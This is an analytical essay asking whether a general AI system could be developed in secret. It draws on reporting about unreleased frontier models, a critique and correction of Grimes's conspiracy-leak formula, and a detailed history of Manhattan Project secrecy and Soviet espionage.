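# Could a general AI system be kept secret? What past secret technical projects suggest

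## What would have to be hidden, and from whom

A general AI system is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a skilled person. Several companies are openly trying to build one. It is less clear whether a company, a state or a single inventor could build one without others finding out. No secretly built general AI system has come to light, so the evidence has to come from wartime weapons work, intelligence programmes, trade secrets and past leaks from AI companies.

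Whether a general AI system can stay secret depends on what has to be hidden and from whom, as the situation in late 2026 shows. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released. Anyone who follows the news can know that such models exist. Some of their results are also public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model family, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But the full extent of what the models can do, the recipe for making them, and the models themselves remain inside the companies. A newspaper reader and a rival's chief scientist would probably disagree about how much is still secret.

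### The system and the project

Most people in the field use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they disagree about where it begins. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets the bar at an AI as good as the best human specialists in every cognitive job. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in levels, with level 4 covering most human cognitive domains and level 5 covering all of them. "Most of the intellectual work people do" is close to level 4 but also requires skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-based definitions, arguing that human cognition is not very general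 and that a definition is inadequate if nobody can measure it.

The disagreement over definitions matters for secrecy because it changes when the secret begins. A developer may build a system that matches a well-educated adult long before it builds one that matches the best specialists. A company could also have a system that many outsiders would call general and deny having "AGI" without lying. Mills reports that the internal models of November 2026 do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That standard is much higher than the level of a skilled person, and her report leaves open whether the models have reached that level.

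A frontier project is an effort to build an AI at or beyond the most capable level of its time. All such projects keep some details confidential, but the holder of a covert project also deliberately hides the project's existence.

A frontier project produces, at least for a while, an internal model, which its developer has trained and may be using but has not released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that this stage can be temporary or last for the model's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. That definition suits a safety auditor, but release is the better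 dividing line for secrecy, because outsiders who can use a model can also test it.

A company's released models may still be a poor guide to the models it keeps internal. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models distilled from it (trained to imitate it). Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also said that the need for revenue, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting work against secrecy.

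### Four things that can be secret

- The existence of the project. During the Second World War the United States hid both the laboratory at Los Alamos and the work that went on there, as PBS recounts. A well-known company cannot hide that it is building AI, but it can hide a particular training run, and Charnock and colleagues list early knowledge of a new run among the things a competitor could gain from disclosures.
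- The capability of the system: which tasks it can do, how well, and how much of the developer's own work it has taken over.
- The method, meaning whatever another team would need to know in order to build something similar.
- The model weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. Whoever copies them has the model, and then needs only enough chips to run it.

A model's capabilities, weights and training methods can be kept secret separately. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber capability, before releasing it. The weights remained guarded. AI Futures Project would like the public to be routinely informed about what the latest systems can do, while terrorists are unable to get the weights. If a thief steals a model's weights and runs them, the thief soon learns what the model can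 do, but the public may learn nothing. Even the thief does not automatically learn how to train the next model.

A secret project can be compartmentalised, which means that each worker gets only the information needed for their own task. These workers know that the project exists but may have little idea how far it has got. According to PBS, many of the thousands of scientists on the atomic bomb project had no official knowledge of what they were making, although some had worked it out by 1945.

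### Who does not know, and who is hiding it

The public learns of a secret mainly from the press or the developer. Competitors can detect one from much less evidence. They hire one another's staff, and they have the expertise to recognize what hints such as an unusual purchase or a sudden silence might mean.

The developer's own government is a separate audience from the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes transparency towards the public from transparency towards a few chosen recipients, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, so officials may know things that voters do not. Officials also do not tell each other everything. AI Futures Project predicts that the leaders of a secret American project would let the President in on the secret, partly because the President would then see a later whistleblower as a traitor. Congress could remain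 unaware of the project throughout.

Foreign intelligence services can steal information without waiting for it to leak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged security at the leading laboratories far too weak to withstand a determined attack by a rival state. Even strict security can fail. At Los Alamos, the security forces listened in on telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015) that they caught no spies there. A service that learns the secret has its own reasons to keep quiet, so others may not find out.

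A developer usually has a motive to keep its system secret from one of these audiences in particular. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could hide a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, lists the possible concerns: public panic, competitors who would race harder, a government that might shut the company down or nationalise it, and adversary states that would steal the system. A company that mainly fears nationalisation, for example, gains little from deceiving the newspapers if officials already know about the system.

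How hard the secret is to keep depends as much on who holds it as on whom it is kept from. An individual or small group has few people who could reveal the secret and no shareholders to inform, but has to find the resources to build the system. A company can raise those resources, but in doing so it takes on customers, suppliers, lenders, and employees who may resign. A state can pay for the work from its own budget, classify it and imprison people who reveal it, but its projects are also targets for foreign spies. Mixed cases are likely, such as a private company working under government protection.

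Whether an individual could fund such a project depends on its cost, which nobody knows much about. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* uses admittedly naive extrapolation to estimate that the burst of AI-driven research it describes would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as the main case. A rich person could pay $70 million, but $2 trillion would strain any state.

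### What a frontier project consists of

A frontier project needs researchers, chips, electricity, data and money, and any of these can reveal it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave figures for several of them in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

The first thing to hide would be the people. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Not all of them are researchers, and far fewer would need to know about any one model. Still, many people think the researchers alone would give a covert project away. *What was the official story for many top physicists*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports a consensus among the poster's acquaintances that the world would notice if top AI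 researchers left their jobs and gathered at a military facility. It then asks how the American government did this with physicists without the world noticing.

AI may also reduce the number of people involved. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026 and increasingly runs experiments. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes an extreme case in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers, and the company can monitor everything those workers do and erase their memories. This reduction in people has not happened yet, at least at Anthropic, where headcount rose more than fivefold while Claude was taking over the coding.

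Chips do the calculations that train and run a model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The other parties include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX and Broadcom. Somebody at each of these firms knows roughly what Anthropic has ordered, and some of the firms sell rival models.

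The chips sit in data centres that use very large amounts of electricity. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* counts this among the serious objections to the idea that such a project could stay secret. It includes a satellite image of Stargate, a data-centre project so large that a football field beside it is a small green rectangle. But the essay also notes that a data centre serving weak models to consumers looks much like one running powerful agents for the company itself. An observer overhead can see the size of the effort but not what it has achieved.

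Whether a model can be kept secret could depend on where its training data comes from. This data is the material the model learns from, such as text, code, images and records of completed tasks. If training required live contact with millions of customers, the developer would have to give them access to an up-to-date model. AI Futures Project, which thinks secret training is feasible, accepts that this would make the model hard to conceal. But concealment may be getting easier. Rai reports that Claude now helps to generate and process training data, and data made in house involves fewer outsiders.

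All the other parts need funding, and the people who provide it want to know what they are paying for. Hindustan Times describes one kind of deal in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Even that company's lenders have an interest in how Anthropic is doing. A state-funded project or a very rich owner could avoid most of this scrutiny, but a company that needs tens of billions from investors can avoid it only if they are willing to fund something it refuses to show them.

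### From leak to exposure

A leak is any escape of secret information, whether or not anyone understands it or acts on it. Exposure happens when a given audience learns of the secret and believes it. A leak leads to exposure only if someone understands what the information means and someone credible tells the audience. Disclosure is the holder's decision to reveal the secret. It can lead to exposure without a leak, but the audience still has to believe it.

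In an invented case, a company finishes a model in March that can do most of its researchers' work. In April one of its engineers writes, under a false name on a hobby forum, that his team now spends its days watching the machine. Eleven people read the post. Ten know nothing about AI, and the eleventh has seen many such boasts and ignores it, so the secret has leaked but has not been exposed to anyone. In June a researcher at a rival firm finds the post, recognises the engineer's turns of phrase, and connects it with his employer's sudden halt in hiring. She tells her director, who believes her. The public and the government hear nothing until the company announces the model in December.

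People could realistically dismiss a true leak. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* asks what an insider could post that would convince people, and expects them to dismiss a claim such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" as hype. The essay is slightly more hopeful about claims that a system has done actual harm. One commenter on the essay thinks a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs, model outputs or a large volume of internal correspondence. Another points out that a company could arrange a steady supply of false leaks in advance to make true ones less credible. This is speculation, but the tactic is plausible because a leak exposes a secret only if people believe it.

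In the invented case, the secret lasted three months against a competitor and nine against the public. Saying only that "it stayed secret for nine months" would mislead anyone who cared about the competitor, so any claim about how long a secret lasted has to specify whom it was kept from. AI Futures Project guesses that three to nine months typically pass between the first existence of a frontier capability and its announcement, an estimate that applies only to the public. In the same essay, it expects the Chinese leadership to find out whether or not Americans do, and cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as a secret kept from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

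## A formula for the chance that someone talks

Anyone who knows a secret may give it away, so the more people share a secret, the sooner it should come out. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) turned this idea into a formula. Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research, wanted to know whether thousands of people could really be hiding a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. His formula needs only a headcount and a leak rate per person, so it is easy to apply to an AI company with a few thousand employees. The idea is sound, but the formula contains a mathematical mistake, and the leak rate is based on very little evidence.

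### The model

Let N be the number of people who know the secret, and let p be each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, all N of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes uses this last quantity as the average number of leaks per year. He assumes that leaks arrive at random and at a steady rate, as cars arrive at a traffic light, which makes them what statisticians call a Poisson process. In such a process the chance of no event in t years is exp(−rate × t). The chance L that the secret has come out by time t is therefore:

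L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The formula covers only leaks from the inside. Spies, satellites and suspicious competitors would add to the risk.

Grimes sets p at 4.09 in a million. With 1,000 people, the chance of exposure is about 0.4% in a year. With 5,000 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic employed in September 2026, it is 2% in a year and 9.6% over five years. Grimes also calculated that the risk stays within 5% for up to 2,521 people over five years, 1,257 over ten, and 125 over a century. Oxford University's press release for the paper, *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), left out the 5% limit and presented 2,521 as the most people who could keep a plot going for five years, although on Grimes's figures a group that size would have a 95% chance of succeeding.

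### Where four in a million comes from

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets inside American government bodies. PRISM was a National Security Agency (NSA) programme for mass surveillance of internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and kept withholding penicillin after doctors knew it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, made the study public in 1972. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unscientific forensic tests, and went public in 1998 when nothing changed.

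Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure in each case had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N). The first three columns of figures below are his, and all three values of p match this formula. The last column is ln 2 divided by the number of years.

| Case | People | Years | p per person per year | Exposures per year, whole organisation |
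|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 0.116 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 0.028 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 0.116 |

Grimes calls his choice generous to the secret-keepers, and in most respects it is. He counted the entire NSA staff of 30,000 and all 6,700 present-day officers of the Public Health Service, although the study mainly concerned the service's much smaller venereal disease division. Counting too many people makes each one seem less likely to leak than they were. Grimes also took the longest durations he thought realistic, and then used the smallest of the three values of p. With the FBI value, which is 60 times larger, his formula gives the 5,000 people a 97% chance of exposure within five years instead of 9.6%.

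One of Grimes's choices raised his estimate of p instead. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the most detailed critique of the model, objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study only from 1947, when in Grimes's view it became unethical. The doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Hagen argues that the model is about how long people can keep a secret, so whether the secret was ethical is irrelevant. Counting all 40 years lowers p to 2.6 in a million, below the figure that Grimes treats as the best case.

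The assumption of one half is also less reliable than it looks. Grimes describes the resulting p as a lower bound, but a secret that came out after six years may have done so early by chance, and one event is little evidence of the underlying rate. Under the model's own assumptions, a standard 95% confidence interval for one case runs from about 1/27 of Grimes's estimate to about five times that estimate, even if the headcount and dates are exactly right.

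Each case gives a rough measure of the exposure rate in the last column, which is the expected number of exposing events per year while the secret is still kept. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. To get p, Grimes had to divide it by a headcount, and *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) calls the headcounts "complete guesswork". The FBI laboratory with 500 people and the NSA with 30,000 have the same exposure rate, because both secrets lasted six years. It is very plausible that secrets come out faster when more people share them, and Hagen agrees, other things being equal. But Grimes assumed this in his model, and nothing in these data shows it.

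### The mathematics

Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as a rate, but it is a probability, so it can never exceed 1. This caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 1 − 1/e, or 63%, however many people know. The correct rate is N times p, which has no upper limit. If a million people knew and p were 4.09 in a million, there would be about four leaks a year on average, and the chance of at least one in the first year would be 98%.

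For a few thousand people the difference is tiny. With 5,000 people over five years, the chance of exposure is 9.7% instead of 9.6%. The difference matters much more for the paper's best-known results. With the rate capped at one a year, the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%. That is why Grimes's four largest imagined plots, which involve between 405,000 and 736,000 people, all reach that level after 3.15 to 3.70 years. With the rate Np, the moon-landing hoax reaches it after 1.8 years instead of 3.7.

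The ceiling also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the formula with a weekly p instead of a yearly one. He found that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks. The yearly version gives about 160 weeks for the same people and nearly the same p.

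A separate error appears when N changes. People who know a secret die or leave, so Grimes let N shrink over time and put the current value into a formula that only works for a constant one. In one of his examples, 5,000 people with a p of 5 in a million halve in number every ten years. The chance that their secret has come out rises to 12% after 14 years and then falls. But L is the chance that exposure has happened at some point up to now, and it cannot go down, since nobody can make the secret secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out in the journal's comments three days after publication. (The journal's editor addressed this commenter as Jonathan Jones.)

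The repair is to add up the risk over time. If N(s) is the number of people who know at time s, then:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ p N(s) ds)

When N is constant, this becomes 1 − exp(−Npt). In the example with the shrinking group, the corrected formula gives about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%. It also works for growing companies. If the number of people who know the secret rises evenly from zero to 5,000 over five years, the risk is about 5% at Grimes's preferred p, the same as if 2,500 people had known throughout.

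In the same thread, the economist Richard Tol argued that even a correct version of the method would not have been new, because the statistician David Cox had published survival models with changing probabilities in 1972. Tol thought this left only the paper's empirical contribution, and that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, who had handled the paper for the journal, replied that nobody had applied the method to conspiracies before and that three estimates were better than none. He also noted that the error with a shrinking N had made exposure look less likely than it was, so the paper's conclusions still held.

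In *Correction*, published five weeks after the original paper, Grimes (2016) accepted the point about changing numbers, added the integral, and withdrew the equation for when the risk peaks. His main results did not change because they used a constant N. However, he kept 1 − (1 − p)^N as the rate, so the 63% ceiling remains in both the correction and the 2021 paper. The ceiling is easy to fix, but Tol's objection about the three observations is harder to answer.

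### Who counts as knowing

A person can leak only what they know. Dentith argues in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that the size of a secret group means little unless we know its structure, since many members may not understand what they are part of. For example, an NSA employee could process data without knowing that the agency had collected it illegally. Grimes concedes that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception should count towards N.

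In his 2021 paper, though, Grimes says the appeal to compartmentalisation "fails utterly" for medical conspiracies, because scientists check one another's claims and would find the fraud. That is a fair answer about a faked vaccine trial, but it does not apply to a company with a secret AI model, which has made no public claim to check.

If only 200 of a company's 5,000 employees know what its internal model can do, p has to be recalculated as well as N. Grimes got his p of 4.09 in a million by dividing one exposure among everyone at the NSA, including people who had never heard of PRISM. Robbins thinks the number involved could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, to pick a figure, then p was about 385 in a million for each person who knew, and the company's 200 insiders have a 32% chance of exposure over five years. Changing N to 200 without changing p would wrongly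 lower the five-year risk from 9.7% to 0.4%.

Correcting both headcounts more than triples the original 9.7% risk, because this company has told 4% of its staff, while the NSA in the example had told 1%. Compartmentalisation still helps, because telling 100 people instead of 200 halves the exposure rate. But a p that Grimes calculated from whole workforces cannot be combined with an N that counts only insiders.

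Counting only the people whom the secret-keepers chose to tell is also too narrow. Dentith points out that none of the three whistleblowers belonged to the conspiracy he exposed. Snowden discovered the surveillance programmes, Buxtun came across the syphilis study through his job, and Whitehurst was checking other people's work. Hagen, defending Grimes, replies that all three were inside the institution, where people are more likely to notice such things. Both points seem right, and they suggest that N should include everyone who could stumble on the secret. If a company briefs 200 people on its model but lets 2,000 open the files, N should be closer to 2,000.

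### Leaks that nobody acted on

Grimes assumes that a single leak from an insider is enough to expose a secret, but his own cases suggest otherwise. Hagen lists three people who spoke about NSA surveillance before Snowden did. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Congress took an interest in Klein's claims, but not much happened. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

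Tuskegee was hardly hidden. The researchers published their findings in medical journals while the study was running, and it was mainly the patients who did not know. Buxtun tried several times to draw attention to it before he succeeded. Hagen also describes a group of African-American professionals, including Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, who wrote an editorial against the study and sent it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

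Grimes therefore estimated the rate at which the public came to believe these secrets, which was lower than the rate at which people leaked them. The model can represent the two separately. If p is the yearly chance that a person leaks, and q is the chance that the audience understands and believes a given leak, the exposure rate is N × p × q. Four people spoke about NSA surveillance and one of them convinced the public, so q was perhaps a quarter in that case, though a single example is weak evidence. The value of q also depends on the audience, and a foreign intelligence service may well have taken Klein seriously in 2006.

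### Independence and the missing cases

The editorial by Jenkins's group also counts against the assumption that people leak independently, because the group's members talked to each other and acted together. A shared grievance can make a whole team more likely to leak at once, and a harsh punishment for one leaker may silence the rest. Grimes recognises that p will vary from one secret to another, depending on how invested people are.

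Because of this variation, a secret's survival is evidence that its keepers are discreet. Suppose an organisation of 5,000 people is equally likely to be as discreet as Grimes's best case or as leaky as the FBI laboratory. By the repaired formula, the chance of exposure within five years is 9.7% if it is discreet and 99.8% if it is leaky, or about 55% on average. If the secret is still safe after five years, the organisation is almost certainly discreet, and the risk over the next five years is only about 10%. Under Grimes's assumption of one fixed p, past survival would not change the estimate of future risk.

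All three of Grimes's cases are also secrets that came out. Hagen stresses that nobody can list the secrets that never did, so nobody knows what share of all secrets the exposed ones represent. Grimes admits that this might make his p too high, but expects his generous headcounts to outweigh it. He adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate is another case selected because it was exposed. If, for each of his three cases, two similar secrets had lasted just as long and were still hidden, the same three exposures would be spread over three times as many years of secrecy, and the exposure rate would fall to a third of its value.

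### Working backwards from a leaky company

Since p is so uncertain, it may be more useful to start with how often a company leaks and work out p from that. Suppose a company of 3,000 people leaks about once a year. Then Np = 1, and p is 1 in 3,000, or 333 in a million. That is about 80 times the value Grimes used for his predictions, and a little above his figure for the FBI. His original formula can't handle this case, because its rate reaches one a year only if p is 1, meaning every employee is certain to talk.

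A p of 1 in 3,000 does not require unusually indiscreet people. At that rate, someone who stayed at the company for 30 years would have about a 1% chance of ever leaking. Grimes's preferred value implies one leak for every 244,000 years of employment, and Robbins doubts that people are that discreet.

If each of the company's leaks exposed the same secret, that secret would have an even chance of lasting a little over eight months. Its chance of lasting three months would be 78%, and its chance of lasting nine months would be 47%. AI Futures Project's guess is that a new capability goes unannounced for three to nine months, so even a company this leaky would often keep the secret until the announcement. A company usually has more than one secret. If its yearly leak were equally likely to expose any of ten secrets, each would have a 93% chance of lasting nine months and a 61% chance of lasting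 five years.

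## The Manhattan Project: unknown to the public, known in Moscow

The American effort to build an atomic bomb is probably the most cited example of a huge project that stayed secret. The Army took it over in the summer of 1942, and most Americans first heard of it when a bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. But by February 1943, Soviet officials were already receiving information from one of its laboratories. The measures that kept the public from finding out for about three years did little to stop spies, and the project stayed secret from the Soviet Union for about eight months at most.

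### A secret with half a million people in it

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to count the workforce, which peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Many workers quit or were fired, so the total number who worked on the project was much higher. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. At Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, a fifth of the construction workers left every month.

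The project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 63% of this to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium, and 21% to Hanford. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, took 4% and employed a couple of thousand people at most. The great majority of the project's half million workers were building or running factories, and they could do that without knowing what the factories were for.

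General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, limited what each person knew. He called this compartmentalisation the heart of security. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an account by the American government's National Counterintelligence Center, the Army applied it to almost everything. The rules restricted talk between divisions, and the physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two of them, joked that he was forbidden to talk to himself. Officials broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could see much of the whole. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant, officials gave the workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

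Many of the scientists hated compartmentalization. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if someone had put together two facts held in different compartments. Szilard fiercely opposed the policy, so his figure may be too high. But James Franck, who thought the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, also said that secrecy had wasted talent and precious time.

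### Editors and congressmen

American newspapers had agreed at the start of the war to follow a voluntary censorship code. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium, plutonium and several other materials. Groves had hesitated over this request, probably because anyone who received the list of forbidden words could work out roughly what the secret was. The editors mostly complied, and Army staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

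The censors also understood that total silence can attract attention. Newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford could print local news about the sites, such as court cases over the land the Army had taken, as long as they didn't discuss what the sites were for. The Army tried to keep Los Alamos out of the news entirely, which was easier because the site was isolated.

Congress was harder to keep uninformed because it had to provide the money. At first the War Department paid for the project out of larger budgets that Congress had already approved. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the following year, which was too much to hide this way. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues therefore briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. AI Futures Project describes the Manhattan Project as a secret kept from Congress, which is nearly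 right, but these seven legislators knew what the money was for and helped keep it from more than 500 others.

In late February, Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that members of Congress were restless about the size and cost of the project and about being told nothing. They had heard about it from their constituents, which is unsurprising given that it employed 120,000 people and had what Patterson called an air of mystery. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he didn't know the nature of the project himself, only that it was the department's most secret and most important one.

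Patterson proposed to satisfy Engel with a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, roads and housing. Stimson and a senior colleague of Engel's then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House by promising him a visit, and in May 1945 he toured Oak Ridge with four other congressmen. The National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that Harry Truman had caused similar trouble as a senator until Stimson persuaded him to drop his inquiry. These were all delaying tactics, and it's not obvious that they would have worked for another two years if the war had gone on.

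### More than 1,500 leaks

The project leaked often. Its official history, which the government finished declassifying in 2014, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, summarises them in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. If the count runs to the end of the war and the workforce averaged around 100,000, there was about one case a year for every 130 workers. That is more than a thousand times the yearly rate per person that Grimes assumed in his formula, but he was estimating how often insiders expose a secret, and none of these leaks exposed the project to the public.

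Most of the cases were careless remarks, and a few involved people who had no secret to leak. Several Protestant ministers in the South, for example, alarmed the investigators by preaching that God's power was greater than the energy in uranium-235. They had got the idea from a religious pamphlet.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, judges the worst to be an article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944, which he reprints in full. Jack Raper, a columnist, had been on holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a "forbidden city" called Los Alamos. Raper described its fences and armed guards, put its population at five or six thousand, and named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He had been told that mechanics there had to pass each piece of work on to somebody else before finishing it, and that people in the area had heard huge explosions.

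Raper did not know what the laboratory was making. He passed on local theories that it was poison gas, new explosives, or a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Groves made sure no other paper took up the story, and the censors stopped *Time* magazine from running a related one. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but learned that he was in his sixties.

Another leak came in late 1943, when several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that the Oak Ridge works were secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The articles revealed the site's purpose but nothing about the physics. The Office of Censorship had them withdrawn before they spread widely.

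A naval lieutenant came closer to the whole truth at a dinner party in March 1945. He wondered aloud when the country would use the atomic bomb, and said that ten pounds of uranium-235 would end the war and that several thousand people were working on the bomb in Tennessee. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* reports that he told investigators he had only guessed. He had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942 and read some speculative magazine articles, and he said that anyone who travelled for the government knew there was a great secret project in Tennessee.

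Nobody put the pieces together in public. The lieutenant did so in front of dinner guests, but no newspaper would have printed his conclusion. Raper could print his story only because he had not understood its significance. Readers also had little reason to think of an atomic bomb. In 1941 the *Montana Standard* had reported that scientists thought it impossible to separate uranium-235, and in wartime a fence with soldiers behind it could hide many things. People in Santa Fe knew that some sort of scientific work was going on at Los Alamos, but the former head of the school on the site said they lost interest after a few months without news. Wellerstein thinks luck also played a part, and he seems right.

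Groves thought the most dangerous leak was a radio programme about the possibility of an atomic explosion. *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces his recollections, in which he says that, as far as he could find out, none of the leaks attracted any particular interest. This was probably true of Germany, although at least one double agent in Lisbon had orders to find out about the project. German physicists held by the British at Farm Hall, a country house, seemed truly surprised by the news of Hiroshima, and some at first took it for propaganda.

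The project's reputation for secrecy comes largely from the people who ran it. Three days after Hiroshima, the *New York Times* quoted the director of the Office of Censorship calling it the "best-kept single secret of the war". The Army promoted the same story so eagerly that Groves got into some trouble because the articles revealed too much about how his security officers worked. Wellerstein disputes that the secret was so well kept even within the United States. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports that he considers the Army's work on an atomic weapon to have been something of an open secret in Washington before Hiroshima.

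### What Moscow knew

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out without help from spies that the Americans were probably building a bomb. American scientists had begun withholding their papers on uranium fission two years earlier to keep the results from Germany, and Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from the journals. A group of Indian physicists drew the same conclusion. Withholding the papers kept the results secret, but people who knew the field could notice the gap and guess the reason for it.

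Spies supplied the rest. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley to stay there so he could learn about the secret work. He and others passed what they learned to party officials, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The FBI and military counterintelligence knew about this by February 1943 and broke up the group, but a new leak to the Soviet consulate followed within about a year. By April 1944 another Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from the project's laboratory in Chicago.

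Nobody caught the spies at Los Alamos during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain, began passing secrets there before he came to America with the British team. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old Harvard graduate, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. They also sent information on separating uranium isotopes. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, supplied a part of the bomb's trigger, and Russell McNutt provided designs for the Oak Ridge plant. Altogether the Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages of technical material.

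Moscow was already discussing information from Fuchs in a cable of 10 April 1945, which American codebreakers later read. The National Counterintelligence Center says that he first passed his knowledge of the bomb to the Russians in June 1945, which therefore looks too late.

*“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the official history in which the project's security officers claim to have prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". They wrote this in 1944, while Hall and Fuchs were spying. The Americans learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war, and they did not identify Fuchs until 1949.

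Spying on the project was easier than publishing a story about it, for several reasons. A spy needed to convince only one well-informed listener, and Soviet physicists could recognise what they were getting. Censorship could not stop a spy from meeting a courier in private. Many gifted scientists of the time also sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the project needed some of them. Oppenheimer had many Communist friends and relatives, but Groves considered him loyal and absolutely essential, and cleared him despite the doubts of security officers.

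Groves's priorities also mattered. He worried a great deal that Congress might cut off the money or investigate him after the war, and Wellerstein counts hiding the project from politicians and the public among the main aims of its security. Groves later told Congress that the system was mainly meant to prevent leaks and indiscretions, rather than to find disloyal people. The FBI and Army intelligence, which disliked each other, also split the job of catching spies.

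### What the spies were worth

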